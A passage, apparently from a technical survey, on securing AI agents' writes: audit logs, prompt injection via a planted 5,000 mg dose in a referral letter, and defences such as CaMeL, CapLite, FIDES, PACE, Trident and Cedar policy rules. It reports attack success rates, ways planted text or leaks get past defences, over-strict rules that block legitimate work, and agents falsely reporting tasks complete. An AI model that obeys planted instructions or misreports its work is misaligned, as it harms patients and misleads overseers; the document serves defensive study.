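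Suppose another team at the firm also runs a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The gateway's record lists all three emails, so the auditor now knows that *c* went out, but not whether anyone approved it. To find out, the auditor also needs a complete list of approvals from the authorisation server. If *c* is missing from that list too, the firm broke its rule. One unapproved email disproves the firm's claim, but to confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's record to an approval.

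Zhao also describes a case in which the gateway shows four emails with attachments but the agent's log shows only three. The extra email came from the agent's account, but a person may have used that account too, so the auditor cannot tell who sent it. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email could resolve this. The ambiguity is a practical reason to give an agent its own identity instead of a shared account.

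In the hospital, the EHR can serve as the gateway because every order has to pass through it to reach the chart. If an agent placed an order with a stray token and left it out of its own log, the EHR's log would still include it. Comparing the two logs works only if the agent cannot alter the EHR's log and that log identifies the program behind each request.

### Fields in a clinical decision record

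A log that records only "medication order created" is of little use to someone investigating an overdose. Zhao finds that the minimum audit fields in the current version of the IETF draft include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient or a drug's dose.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) provide a fuller model in *ClinGuard*, a prototype that checks an agent's proposals for coordinating care before they take effect. In a worked example, the agent proposes sending a referral packet to a nursing facility, but a mandatory screening form is missing. The decision record lists the data the agent used, the rules and their versions, the facilities it considered and why it rejected them, the verdict ("revise") and the pending sign-off.

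The example identifies the person who must sign only as a case manager, and it has no field for the grant that authorised the agent. Zhao's sample log entries do name the user, the agent's version and the grant. Combining the two gives a suitable list for the amoxicillin order:

| Field | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Person and grant | The doctor's ID, the grant's number and its scopes | Authorisation server |
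| Agent | The assistant's client ID, software version and model | Host |
| Request | The doctor's instruction and its time | Host |
| Exact action | Patient, drug, 500 mg, three times a day | Host and EHR |
| Data used | The allergy list's version and when the host read it | Host |
| Checks | Each rule's version and result | Enforcement point |
| Sign-off | Who approved the order, what they approved and when | EHR |
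| Outcome | The order number, or the reason for refusal | EHR |
| Shared identifier | One number that links all these entries | Every system |

In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's log entry for an email lacks the shared identifier, and the firm has lost the authorisation server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether the email had approval.

ClinGuard stores references to patient records, along with fingerprints of the data, so an investigator can confirm what the system had at the time without keeping a second copy of the chart. In bench tests, adding an entry to the log took less than 0.05 milliseconds, even when it already held 100,000 entries. Wu and colleagues have not tested the system in live care or built the connection that would write to a commercial EHR.

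ClinGuard's log is a signed hash chain, and under the design, the hospital regularly publishes the latest fingerprint to an outside witness. This would reveal whether someone had cut off the end of the log, but not whether an order had bypassed ClinGuard entirely. To find such orders, the hospital has to compare the EHR's list of new orders with the decision records, for instance every night. An order under the assistant's identity with no matching record means that either the logging failed or the order bypassed the checks.

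## Whether the instruction behind a write can be trusted

A narrow credential and a complete log do not stop an authorised assistant from placing an order that a stranger asked for. Suppose the hospital adds a fifth tool, `read_document`, which returns the text of letters in a patient's chart. A doctor opens a chart and types, "Read the referral letter, then start the patient on amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day." Someone has planted a sentence in the letter that gives the dose as 5,000 mg. An undefended host adds the letter to the conversation alongside the doctor's message, and the model may request an order for 5,000 mg. The doctor's token covers the order, so the EHR accepts it unless the EHR checks doses itself.

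The planted text need not be an instruction. A false statement that the patient has taken ten times the usual dose before could have the same effect. A second agent that reviews the order may not help. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which covers medical systems where several agents discuss a case, points out that text planted in the patient's record reaches every agent at once, so none of them has clean input on which to base a disagreement.

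Newer models resist many of these attacks, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. Attacks on it as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with a hundred. The paper also cites a study of twelve defences that rely on training, prompting or filtering. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but exceeded 90% for most when attackers adapted to the defence.

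### Biba's integrity rule

Computer security had a rule against this problem long before language models. Biba's integrity model of 1977 gives each program and each piece of data a level of trustworthiness. Let *L*(*s*) be the level of a program *s* and *L*(*o*) the level of some data *o*. In one version of the model, when *s* reads *o*, the program's level becomes

min(*L*(*s*), *L*(*o*)),

and it may then change only data at or below its new level. If the chart and the doctor's message are at level 2 and the letter is at level 1, the assistant drops to level 1 when it reads the letter and can no longer write in the chart.

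A stricter version forbids the program to read the content at all. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) prefers the less strict version for language models, which lets them read the content, because a model that cannot read it does worse work.

An ordinary agent breaks the rule because the model receives the doctor's message and the letter as a single stream of text. Similarly, text typed into a web form could once become part of a database command. Programmers fixed this by setting the command's structure first and inserting the user's text afterwards as data. As Narisetty and colleagues explain, this works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

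### Why the risk belongs to the session

Under Biba's rule, whether a write is safe depends on what the agent has already read. Model Context Protocol makes a similar point about data theft, using the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent becomes dangerous when it has all three, so a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. In one demonstration, researchers combined a malicious calendar event with a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Doshi and colleagues describe another case, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private code on GitHub and publish it in a public contribution.

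An agent needs only untrusted content and a write tool to make a harmful write. The hospital assistant, for example, can order an overdose without access to any private data. Its `read_document` tool changes nothing, and `create_medication_order` is fairly safe while only the doctor's message shapes the order. Each tool might pass review separately, but in a session that offers both, the author of a letter the assistant reads can influence a prescription.

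A host can mark a session as tainted once untrusted content enters it, and from then on refuse writes or ask a person to approve them. MCP's `openWorldHint` could help the host decide when to mark a session, since it indicates that a tool's output may come from outside. But `read_document` reads from the hospital's own EHR, so an honest supplier might set the hint to false even though a stranger wrote the letter. The hospital has to track where the document came from as well as which system stores it.

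Tainting whole sessions also blocks a lot of legitimate work. A doctor who opens one outside letter in the morning might need to approve every order until a new session begins. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that assigning sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the amount of work blocked. The hospital could, for example, have one agent read letters and another place orders. The messages between agents still need labels, and the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

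Two methods let an agent use untrusted data, such as a letter, and still write. The host can fix the list of writes before the agent reads anything untrusted, or it can label data by source and keep untrusted data out of certain tool-call arguments. CaMeL, a system from 2025, combined both methods. One model writes a program from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

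With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. They also report that its developers showed information could still leak indirectly, for instance through errors that an attacker triggers.

### CapLite: fix the writes before reading

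CapLite, the defence that Xu and colleagues built for small models, uses a fixed list of calls in place of CaMeL's program. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A planner, which sees only the user's message and the tool definitions, lists at most ten calls. It copies each argument from the message or leaves a placeholder. After this, no other component can add, remove or reorder a write.
2. A reader makes up to ten read-only calls and may change its lookups in response to what it finds.
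3. A binder fills the placeholders by choosing from values that code has extracted from the results. A separate composer writes free text, such as the body of an email.
4. A mediator, which is ordinary code, checks each write before it runs. Every argument that decides whom or what the write affects, such as a recipient or an amount, must appear exactly in the user's message.

An amount of 1 does not match a message that mentions 100. If any check fails, the remaining writes do not run.

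CapLite guarantees that it runs only the planned writes, in order and without skipping any, though it may stop before the end of the list. It also guarantees that each authority-bearing argument in those writes is a value that the user either stated in the request or confirmed.

For the doctor's request, the planner commits one order for amoxicillin at 500 mg before the reader opens the letter. The host fills in the patient from the open chart. The 5,000 mg dose planted in the letter therefore cannot change the order, and a planted request for an opioid cannot add a second order. If the doctor had asked for "the dose in the referral letter", the message would contain no dose, and CapLite would ask the doctor to confirm a value.

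The guarantee depends on the message being the user's own words. If the doctor pastes the whole letter into the chat window, 5,000 becomes a value stated in the request. *Composable Trust for Language Models* describes a finer scheme that separates the user's request from data the user pasted, and refuses an action that comes only from the pasted data. CapLite also checks values one at a time, so if a message names two drugs and two doses, an order that swaps the doses would pass.

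CapLite would also misclassify the hospital tool's `times_per_day` argument, which sets how often to give the drug. It sorts arguments by name and treats any whose name contains "date", "time" or "day" as a time, and it doesn't require times to appear in the request. If the doctor left out the frequency, the agent could use a number from the letter instead. In a check of 79 arguments of write tools, Xu and colleagues found 17 that a separate AI labeller marked as authority-bearing but CapLite's rules did not, mostly dates and times. A hospital would have to classify its tools' arguments by hand.

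CapLite also leaves free text and the final answer unconstrained. In one AgentDojo attack, the planted text is only an instruction to include a particular sentence in the reply, and CapLite's reply included it. If a planted dose appeared in the assistant's summary of the letter, the doctor might believe it.

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite in November 2026 on 15 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. None of 13,935 attacks produced a harmful write, but CapLite completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents. Gemma-4-12B lost about as much as the average, but Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost far more:

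| Model | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | With CapLite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.9% | 46.2% |

About 43% of the failures without an attack came from plans with missing or wrong writes. A stronger model would probably avoid some of these, but CapLite's fixed list can't branch on what the reader finds, whichever model is used. Another 8–12% of the failures came from requests for confirmation that nobody was there to answer. Some of those tasks would succeed in a hospital with a doctor present. The defence uses 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent.

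CaMeL did no better on these models. It completed 27.2% of tasks under attack, and with one model its programs failed to run 68% of the time. It let through 20 of the 13,935 attacks.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as programs use the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called FIDES. Write 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted. Anything the model produces gets the highest label among its inputs, so

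label(output) = max(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ)).

A strict policy allows a write only if the choice of tool and every argument are labeled 0 (trusted). Once the model has read the letter, every later request is labeled 1 (untrusted), so the policy blocks the order even if the dose is correct.

FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted results out of the model's context. When `read_document` returns the letter, the host stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool or have an isolated model summarise the contents, while its own context stays trusted. The policy can then require label 0 (trusted) for the tool and the arguments that matter, and accept label 1 (untrusted) elsewhere. In an email tool, for example, the recipient must come from trusted data, but the body can contain text from a web page.

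*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that work through a screen, where trusted buttons and untrusted messages appear side by side. The method hides the whole screen at first, then reveals only the parts it can identify as the application operator's own text.

At the hospital, FIDES would allow the 500 mg order because the drug and dose come from the doctor's message. It would block an order that took its dose from the letter's variable. If the labels are right and the policy covers the tool, FIDES guarantees that untrusted data cannot choose a write or fill its protected arguments. The guarantee does not cover what a message says.

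In the 2025 tests, FIDES with suitable policies stopped every AgentDojo attack. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. With the policies switched off, FIDES's added use of variables reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) decides on each call just before it runs. It freezes the call's arguments and looks each one up in its record of earlier values and their sources. It then makes two checks. The path check looks for a recorded route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. The authority check compares the call's effects with permissions that code has derived from the user's request, including limits on resources and arguments.

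The certified version of PACE runs a call only if no recorded route from untrusted data reaches an unsafe effect through it, and the request authorises each of its declared effects. If the letter recommends "ten times the usual dose" and the model writes 5,000, the number matches nothing in the letter, so the route may not be recorded and the path check may miss it. The authority check could still refuse the order, because the doctor authorised 500 mg. FIDES is stricter here because it treats anything the model writes after reading the letter as untrusted, whatever the wording.

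Li and colleagues tested PACE in October 2026. On AgentDojo, it stopped most attacks and lost few tasks. The attack figures below are for the most successful type of attack on each model:

| Model | Successful attacks, undefended → PACE | Tasks completed, undefended → PACE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100% → 8.1% | 73.8% → 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% → 5.1% | 75.7% → 75.3% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% → 0% | 62.6% → 59.7% |

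The tests used a more permissive version than the certified one, so these results do not show that the certified version has almost no drawbacks. The permissive version can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the authority check approves it. The formal guarantee about routes then no longer holds for that call.

In a separate test of PACE's components on Qwen-3.8-27B, the undefended agent completed 76.8% of a sample of AgentDojo tasks. It completed 13.6% with only the path check and 64.6% with only the authority check. No AgentDojo attack in the sample succeeded against the authority check alone. Much of PACE's protection therefore seems to come from comparing the call with the user's request, as CapLite does. Even the full system halved the share of tasks completed, from 66.7% to 33.3%, in a sample from AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

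The same tests cast some doubt on CaMeL's near-perfect record. Li and colleagues report that the worst type of attack succeeded 36.1% of the time against CaMeL on GPT-5.6-luna. The two teams used different models, attacks and adaptations of CaMeL, so it is unclear which result a new user should expect.

All of these systems need someone to assign the first label. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring MCP servers to label each tool with what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A host could then block private data from reaching a tool that writes to external systems, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". The proposal has a formal model but no measurements of completed tasks. The EHR's server is well placed to label outside letters, because it has information about how each document arrived. A missing label can undo the protection. Narisetty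 and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, such data would count as untrusted.

Labels also have to persist after the session ends. Suppose the assistant copies the planted dose into a draft note, which the policy allows because a note is free text. If the EHR stores the note without a label, a later session may treat it as the hospital's own data. *Trident* (2026), a design that builds on these systems, treats anything an agent wrote in an earlier task as untrusted.

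### When the agent has to act on what it reads

A useful assistant must sometimes choose its actions based on the data it reads. For example, a doctor may ask it to check a patient's kidney function and lower a drug's dose if the result is poor. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions completes it correctly for every possible value of the data. The doctor's request is data-dependent because a poor result requires a new order and a normal one doesn't.

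CapLite cannot complete this task from one instruction, because its list of writes cannot branch. The doctor would have to read the result and then ask for the new dose. Xu and colleagues tested letting the planner add writes after reading. Task completion under attack rose only from 26.1% to 27.0% on eight models, but 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, up from none. CaMeL's programs can branch, but in Li and colleagues' tests it completed at most 3.75% of AgentDyn's tasks with any of the three models.

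Labels can solve the kidney example if the result comes from a source that outsiders cannot write to. The hospital could declare numeric results from its own laboratory trusted, and the model could then read them and choose the dose. A scanned report from an outside clinic or a comment field that anyone can fill in would not qualify. The hospital also has to be right about who can write to the source, because a planted value in a trusted field passes every label check.

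For untrusted sources, *Trident* gives the planner answers from a short list in place of the text. A separate model with no tools reads the letter and answers a question such as "Which of these three antibiotics does it recommend?" A monitor charges each answer against a budget, and a choice among *n* options costs log₂ *n* bits. If β is the budget for answers and σ the budget for signals such as "succeeded" or "failed", an attacker who controls the letter can choose among at most

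2^(β+σ)

courses of action, with the user's input and the models' random choices held fixed. One answer with three options and one signal make at most 2^(log₂ 3 + 1) = 6.

The planner can't receive a dose as free text from the letter, but the hospital could look up the dose for the chosen antibiotic in its own dosing table. *Trident* uses this method for payments. An email can affect which supplier the agent pays, but the account number must come from the company's records, and a fixed cap limits the amount.

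The budget limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how harmful each one is. A single yes-or-no answer about whether a patient has tolerated penicillin could decide whether the assistant orders a dangerous drug. FIDES has the same weakness if its policy accepts yes-or-no answers from untrusted text. Short answers are better suited to choices where every option is safe.

*Trident*'s developers tested it in November 2026 on 45 tasks that required reading untrusted data, using GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. It completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model, and averaged higher than every other defence in the comparison. However, they granted every approval request and, in the main runs, set the budgets too high to limit anything. The results therefore show that an agent can do much of this work without its planner reading the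 raw text, but not how much it could do under a tight budget.

Some requests, such as "Do what the referral letter says," leave everything to the document. *Trident* acknowledges that no policy can always separate the user's intention from an attacker's in such cases. Narisetty and colleagues note that nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure, and they consider this the deepest open problem in the field. For now, the hospital could have the assistant prepare a pending order that marks the dose as coming from the letter, and let the doctor decide whether to sign it.

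## Rules checked at every write

A genuine instruction can still lead to a wrong order. The doctor may have the wrong chart open, or the model may mistake a failed allergy lookup for an empty allergy list. No attacker is involved and every label on the data is correct, so the defences against planted text let the order through. To catch it, the hospital needs code that checks each order against the hospital's rules.

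Many tools do not make this comparison. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. The benchmark's cancellation tool may check that a booking exists without checking that the policy allows the cancellation. With GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures left wrong data in the database and produced no error message or other sign of a problem in the transcript.

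### How an enforcement point decides

An enforcement point receives each call before the tool runs. Reddy and colleagues call each of their checks a gate and define it as a function:

gate(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

A gate changes no data, calls no model, and always returns the same result for the same inputs. Jin and colleagues run Agentao's strictest safety checks before the ordinary rules, so a broad rule allowing a tool cannot override them.

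The database state matters because a well-formed call can still be forbidden. *LEANGUARD* (2026) points out that whether a call is allowed may depend on earlier actions, an earlier authorisation, or whether the agent has already tried the same operation. The enforcement point therefore needs facts about the session, and it should not get them from the model. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), the gate collects facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so its facts don't change if the model writes "I have checked the allergies".

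Someone also has to decide whether a call goes through when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let it through so that a bug doesn't block good calls. That is reasonable on a benchmark, but a hospital should block a drug order if a check crashes.

Many teams now write such rules as "policy-as-code", in files separate from the application and often in a purpose-built language such as AWS's open-source Cedar. Staff can review, test and version a Cedar rule without reading the rest of the host's code.

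### One rule and two calls

Here is a Cedar rule for the hospital's ordering tool:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"create_medication_order",
  resource
)
when {
  context.patients_confirmed == 1 &&
  context.order_patient == context.confirmed_patient &&
  context.allergies_read_for == context.order_patient &&
  context.dose_mg <= context.max_dose_mg
};
```

The Cedar rule for medication orders permits an order only if the session has exactly one confirmed patient, the order is for that patient, the agent has read that patient's allergies, and the dose is within the pharmacy's limit. Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule matches, so it blocks an order that fails any of these conditions and a call to any tool that no rule mentions.

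The host supplies the facts under `context`. It takes the confirmed patient from the chart the doctor has open, and the dose limit from the pharmacy's table. It sets `allergies_read_for` only when `get_allergies` returns successfully. Suppose the doctor asks for 500 mg of amoxicillin for patient 1042, once on a normal day and once when the allergy service is down:

| Condition | Allergy lookup succeeded | Allergy lookup timed out |
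|---|---|---|
| One patient confirmed | Yes, 1042 | Yes, 1042 |
| Order is for that patient | Yes | Yes |
| Allergies read for that patient | Yes | No |
| Dose within the limit | Yes, 500 mg against 1,000 mg | Yes, 500 mg against 1,000 mg |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

In the first case, the host forwards the order to the EHR. In the second, it refuses the order, even if the model has assumed that the patient has no allergies. The host returns the reason for the refusal, and the model can call `get_allergies` again. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, reports which argument failed which condition and includes that condition's source code, so the model can correct the specific problem. If the lookup keeps failing, the host never forwards the order.

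This is still the weaker kind of allergy check because it does not compare the drug with the list. That comparison requires another condition and a table of related drugs.

### How much of a policy can become code

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that most don't state the rules they test. About 61% give the agent no requirements. Another 24% give only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", which code cannot enforce until someone defines "unsafe".

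They then examined three benchmarks with specific rules: the airline tasks, an in-car voice assistant, and MedAgentBench, which simulates an electronic health record system. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules in scope (74%). Of those 93, 88 needed only simple measures, mostly checking a call's arguments against the database, but also fixed formats, a confirmation step or a standard reply. The other five required the software to track the order of calls or the flow of information.

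The share was lowest for health records, at 34 of 57 rules, compared with 42 of 51 for the airline and 17 of 18 for the car. But MedAgentBench had no safety policy of its own, and Hong and colleagues assembled 88 rules for it using a language model and their automated hazard analysis. A real hospital's policy might give a different share.

### The MedAgentBench experiments

Hong and colleagues ran GPT-5 on MedAgentBench in three set-ups. In the first, the model had two generic web tools and wrote its own requests to the record system. In the second, it had eight typed tools, one for each kind of request. The third added guardrails, their term for checks in code that can refuse a call. The system prompt contained the full policy in all three.

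| | Raw web calls | Typed tools | Typed tools with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, 300 ordinary tasks | 39% | 23% | 0% |
| Unsafe runs, 50 adversarial tasks | 78% | 62% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 64% | 59% | 67% |

The first two columns show that written instructions are a weak control. Although none of the ordinary tasks called for a violation, in more than a third of the runs with raw web calls the model broke a rule it had been given. Typed tools reduced violations considerably, probably because the model has less to construct when it uses them.

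The guardrails encode 23 of the 88 rules, and a run counts as unsafe only if it breaks at least one of those 23. The guardrails refuse every call that would do so, so the 0% follows from the design. A run in the third column could still break one of the uncoded rules, such as a limit on dosage units, and count as safe. For the other set-ups, Hong and colleagues counted violations by running the same checks to record violations without blocking them.

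The adversarial tasks have the same scope. A language model wrote each task so that the user tries to get the agent to break one of the 23 rules. The tasks show that a persuasive user cannot talk the agent past a coded rule, but they do not test an attacker who looks for rules that were not coded.

Task completion, by contrast, was actually measured. The gain over typed tools alone is larger than chance would explain, but the difference from raw web calls could be noise. The in-car assistant's completion rate rose from 59% to 72% with guardrails. Nobody measured completion on the adversarial tasks, where a good agent should often refuse.

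### Rules written by a machine

Coding 23 rules by hand takes time, and a hospital may have hundreds. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, gave the same 88-rule policy to a pipeline that writes Cedar rules automatically. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules. Cedar's software then checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, while a second model compares them with the original text. If either finds a problem, Gemini tries again. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe further checks from the code that Hong's team wrote.

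Mondl and colleagues tested their rules by replaying recorded MedAgentBench runs, including runs from all three of Hong's set-ups. The rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs that contained an attempted write. The researchers interpret the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 guardrails do.

The rules probably cover more, but the replay is weak evidence about safety. Of the 358 runs, 259 came from ordinary tasks, and the rules blocked 253 of those. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both block a write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. If a recorded run contains no confirmation that the software recognises, these rules block every write in it, whether the dose is right or wrong. In live use, unlike in a replay, the agent could respond by asking the doctor, and the order might then go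 through.

The replay measures only how strict the rules are, since a single rule that refused all writes would have scored 358 out of 358. To measure safety, someone would have to mark which of the recorded writes were harmful, then count how many harmful and harmless ones the rules refused.

Some of that strictness looks accidental. One transcribed rule requires every service request, such as a request for a procedure, to have the priority "stat", meaning immediate. The rule copies a restriction in the benchmark's server, and it fired 280 times. Another rule blocks "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. Together, they block every routine request that states its priority.

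Yu and colleagues looked for such defects systematically. Their compiler also uses a language model to extract rules from a written policy, and checks each rule against the tools' definitions. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline tasks and 13% for a set of retail tasks. One rule blocked every tool, including the two needed to log in, until the user had logged in. Another would have required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status.

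They also used replay to look for rules that block legitimate work, a purpose it suits. They ran their rules over recordings of tasks that an agent had completed correctly without any gate. A rule that refuses many calls in those runs is probably blocking legitimate work. During development, this exposed one rule that refused 95.9% of such calls.

In live tests, the surviving rules reduced the share of writes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The airline agent also made only 116 writes instead of 353, but its success rate improved on the stricter measures, which require it to complete the same task several times in a row.

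Rules written by people need the same scrutiny. The four gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote raised success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, but nearly all of the gain came from the gate for cancellations. In the audit, all 161 of that gate's refusals were correct, compared with only 5% of another gate's. A hospital that tracked only its overall error rate could keep a rule that is usually wrong for years without noticing.

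### Why the check belongs on the write

A correct rule can still fail if it is in the wrong part of the software. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to enforce a bank's rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes anything. The comparison used DeepSeek-v4-Pro on 97 simulated customer-service tasks.

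The first method divided the work into phases, including greeting, verification, planning and execution. Code determined the current phase and offered the model only that phase's tools. If the agent reached the execution phase with an unverified customer, the code sent it back to verification. The second method let the agent work in any order but added one rule at the tool boundary, which intercepted any write attempted before the customer was verified and returned an instruction to verify first.

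| | Tasks with a write before verification | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| Limits by phase | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Rule at the tool boundary | 0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

When the rule was checked at the boundary, none of the 467 writes ran before verification. The table's percentages are shares of tasks, and 4.3% and 4.4% each represent four tasks, so the numbers alone are weak evidence, and the explanation for them is more persuasive.

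The phase system checked the agent's place in the workflow but not the write itself. Its code inferred the phase from the state of the conversation and could get it wrong. Leaving a tool off the phase's menu hid it from the model but did not block it. If the model sent a write when the code had placed the agent in an advice phase, the write still ran. Lim and colleagues conclude that the system routed the agent's actions without blocking any.

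The phases also removed tools the agent needed and caused repeated retries, and the share of writes with correct arguments fell from 72% to 53%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which was much worse at verifying customers, the phases did cut the share of tasks with an early write from 41.7% to 11.7%, but the success rate fell from 0.250 to 0.053.

The boundary rule more than doubled the cost per task, partly because verification lengthened some conversations. The success rate with the rule was too close to the baseline's to count as an improvement. Lim and colleagues tested the rule on only one model, with one run per task and with the relevant bank documents already in the prompt. Those limits apply to the success rate and the cost, but the block on early writes should hold for any model because the rule does not depend on the model's behaviour.

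### A second model as the checker

Fixed rules cannot check whether a sentence in a report is true. A second language model might be able to, and many products use one to review an agent's actions. In October 2026, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues compared fixed rules with language-model review in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*.

Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, wrote summaries of findings, drafts for cancer case conferences and updates on follow-up scans for 48 synthetic cases in a simulated radiology department. Most cases had a second version in which one document included a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that places a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked with ordinary permissions only, then with 11 fixed rules, and then with the rules and a checker model. Three radiologists had defined the correct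 statements in advance.

| | Permissions only | With rules | With rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| The same, with a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Blocks that prevented an error | None made | 71 of 196 | 191 of 595 |

The rules alone reduced errors slightly, which may be due to chance, and adding the checker produced a further small reduction that probably isn't. The choice of agent mattered more than either. When agents had only permissions, error rates ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

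These results look much worse than the 0% on MedAgentBench because the two studies define an error differently. Hong and colleagues counted violations of the rules they had coded. Eminovic and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the radiologists' answers, so their errors include mistakes that no rule covered. This second measure is closer to what a patient would care about.

The rules mostly checked sources, for example that a cited document existed, was the current version and belonged to the right patient, and that any phone call the agent mentioned was in the record. A statement can pass all of these checks and still be false, for example by naming the wrong lung. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that had one, and equally often whether or not they later made a serious error. They seem to have read the false statement and believed it.

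The checker could compare sources and look for contradictions, but it was imprecise. About two-thirds of all blocks stopped a correct action, whether the rules ran alone or both layers ran together. This did not reduce task completion, because the agents could revise each blocked action twice. In a hospital, some of those blocks would take up a person's time. Replacing the checker, a 31-billion-parameter model that ran locally, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reduce errors further for the two agents tested.

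Refusing by default also caused unnecessary blocks. One of the 11 rules rejected any claim about the status of a report or examination if nobody had written a check for it, and this rule caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks. Most of them stopped statements that a task was complete. The hospital could reduce this number by writing the missing checks, while still refusing by default.

A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 runs in which a rule correctly blocked at least one write. Sometimes the agent deleted only the claim that the rule had rejected and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

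A model checker is also slower. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that has a model review every write, simulations took 74% longer, whereas their own gate takes microseconds per decision. The radiology study's arrangement makes sense for a hospital. The fixed rules run first, the checker reviews only the writes that pass them, and the action is blocked if the checker fails to respond. A fooled checker therefore cannot approve a write that the rules forbid.

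### What rules miss

Hong and colleagues sorted the rules that code could not enforce into four groups: the agent's tone and manner, the ban on invented information, set procedures for conversations, and rules that call for common sense. The airline's policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as asking. A developer could write code that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I'd like my money back" gets nothing. A comparable change at a hospital might be to replace "avoid opioids where possible" with a fixed list of diagnoses and doses.

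An enforcement point also cannot catch an order that the agent fails to place, because it acts only on the calls it receives. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) starts from a classical result that monitors of this kind enforce safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. A monitor can enforce "no order before the allergies are read" because the first bad call reveals the violation. It cannot enforce "the doctor eventually hears about every urgent finding", because the agent could always report the finding later. The hospital can make the second rule enforceable by setting a deadline or by refusing to close the task until the doctor has been told. In the radiology study, 55% of the high-severity violations arose when the agent reported a task as complete, some because it had not sent a required query.

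The classical theory also assumes that the monitor judges each condition correctly. For an agent, some conditions depend on judgements that can be wrong, and a mistake may be irreversible.

The last gap is that Cedar is stateless, so it evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. The amoxicillin rule works only because the host records the successful allergy lookup and sends that record to Cedar along with the order. Mondl and colleagues needed a separate program to compute more than a dozen such facts, including whether a call names a different patient from earlier calls and whether it repeats an earlier write.

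A rule is only as reliable as the facts it checks. In the Cedar study, the allergy rule depends on a fact that the program sets when an earlier user message matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none". Cedar's software can verify that the rule is valid, but not that anyone looked at the allergy list. Rules also differ in how they handle missing facts. If the session's history is unavailable, the allergy rule refuses the order, but the rule against mixing patients does nothing. Because the base policy allows whatever no other rule forbids, calls that mix patients can then go through.

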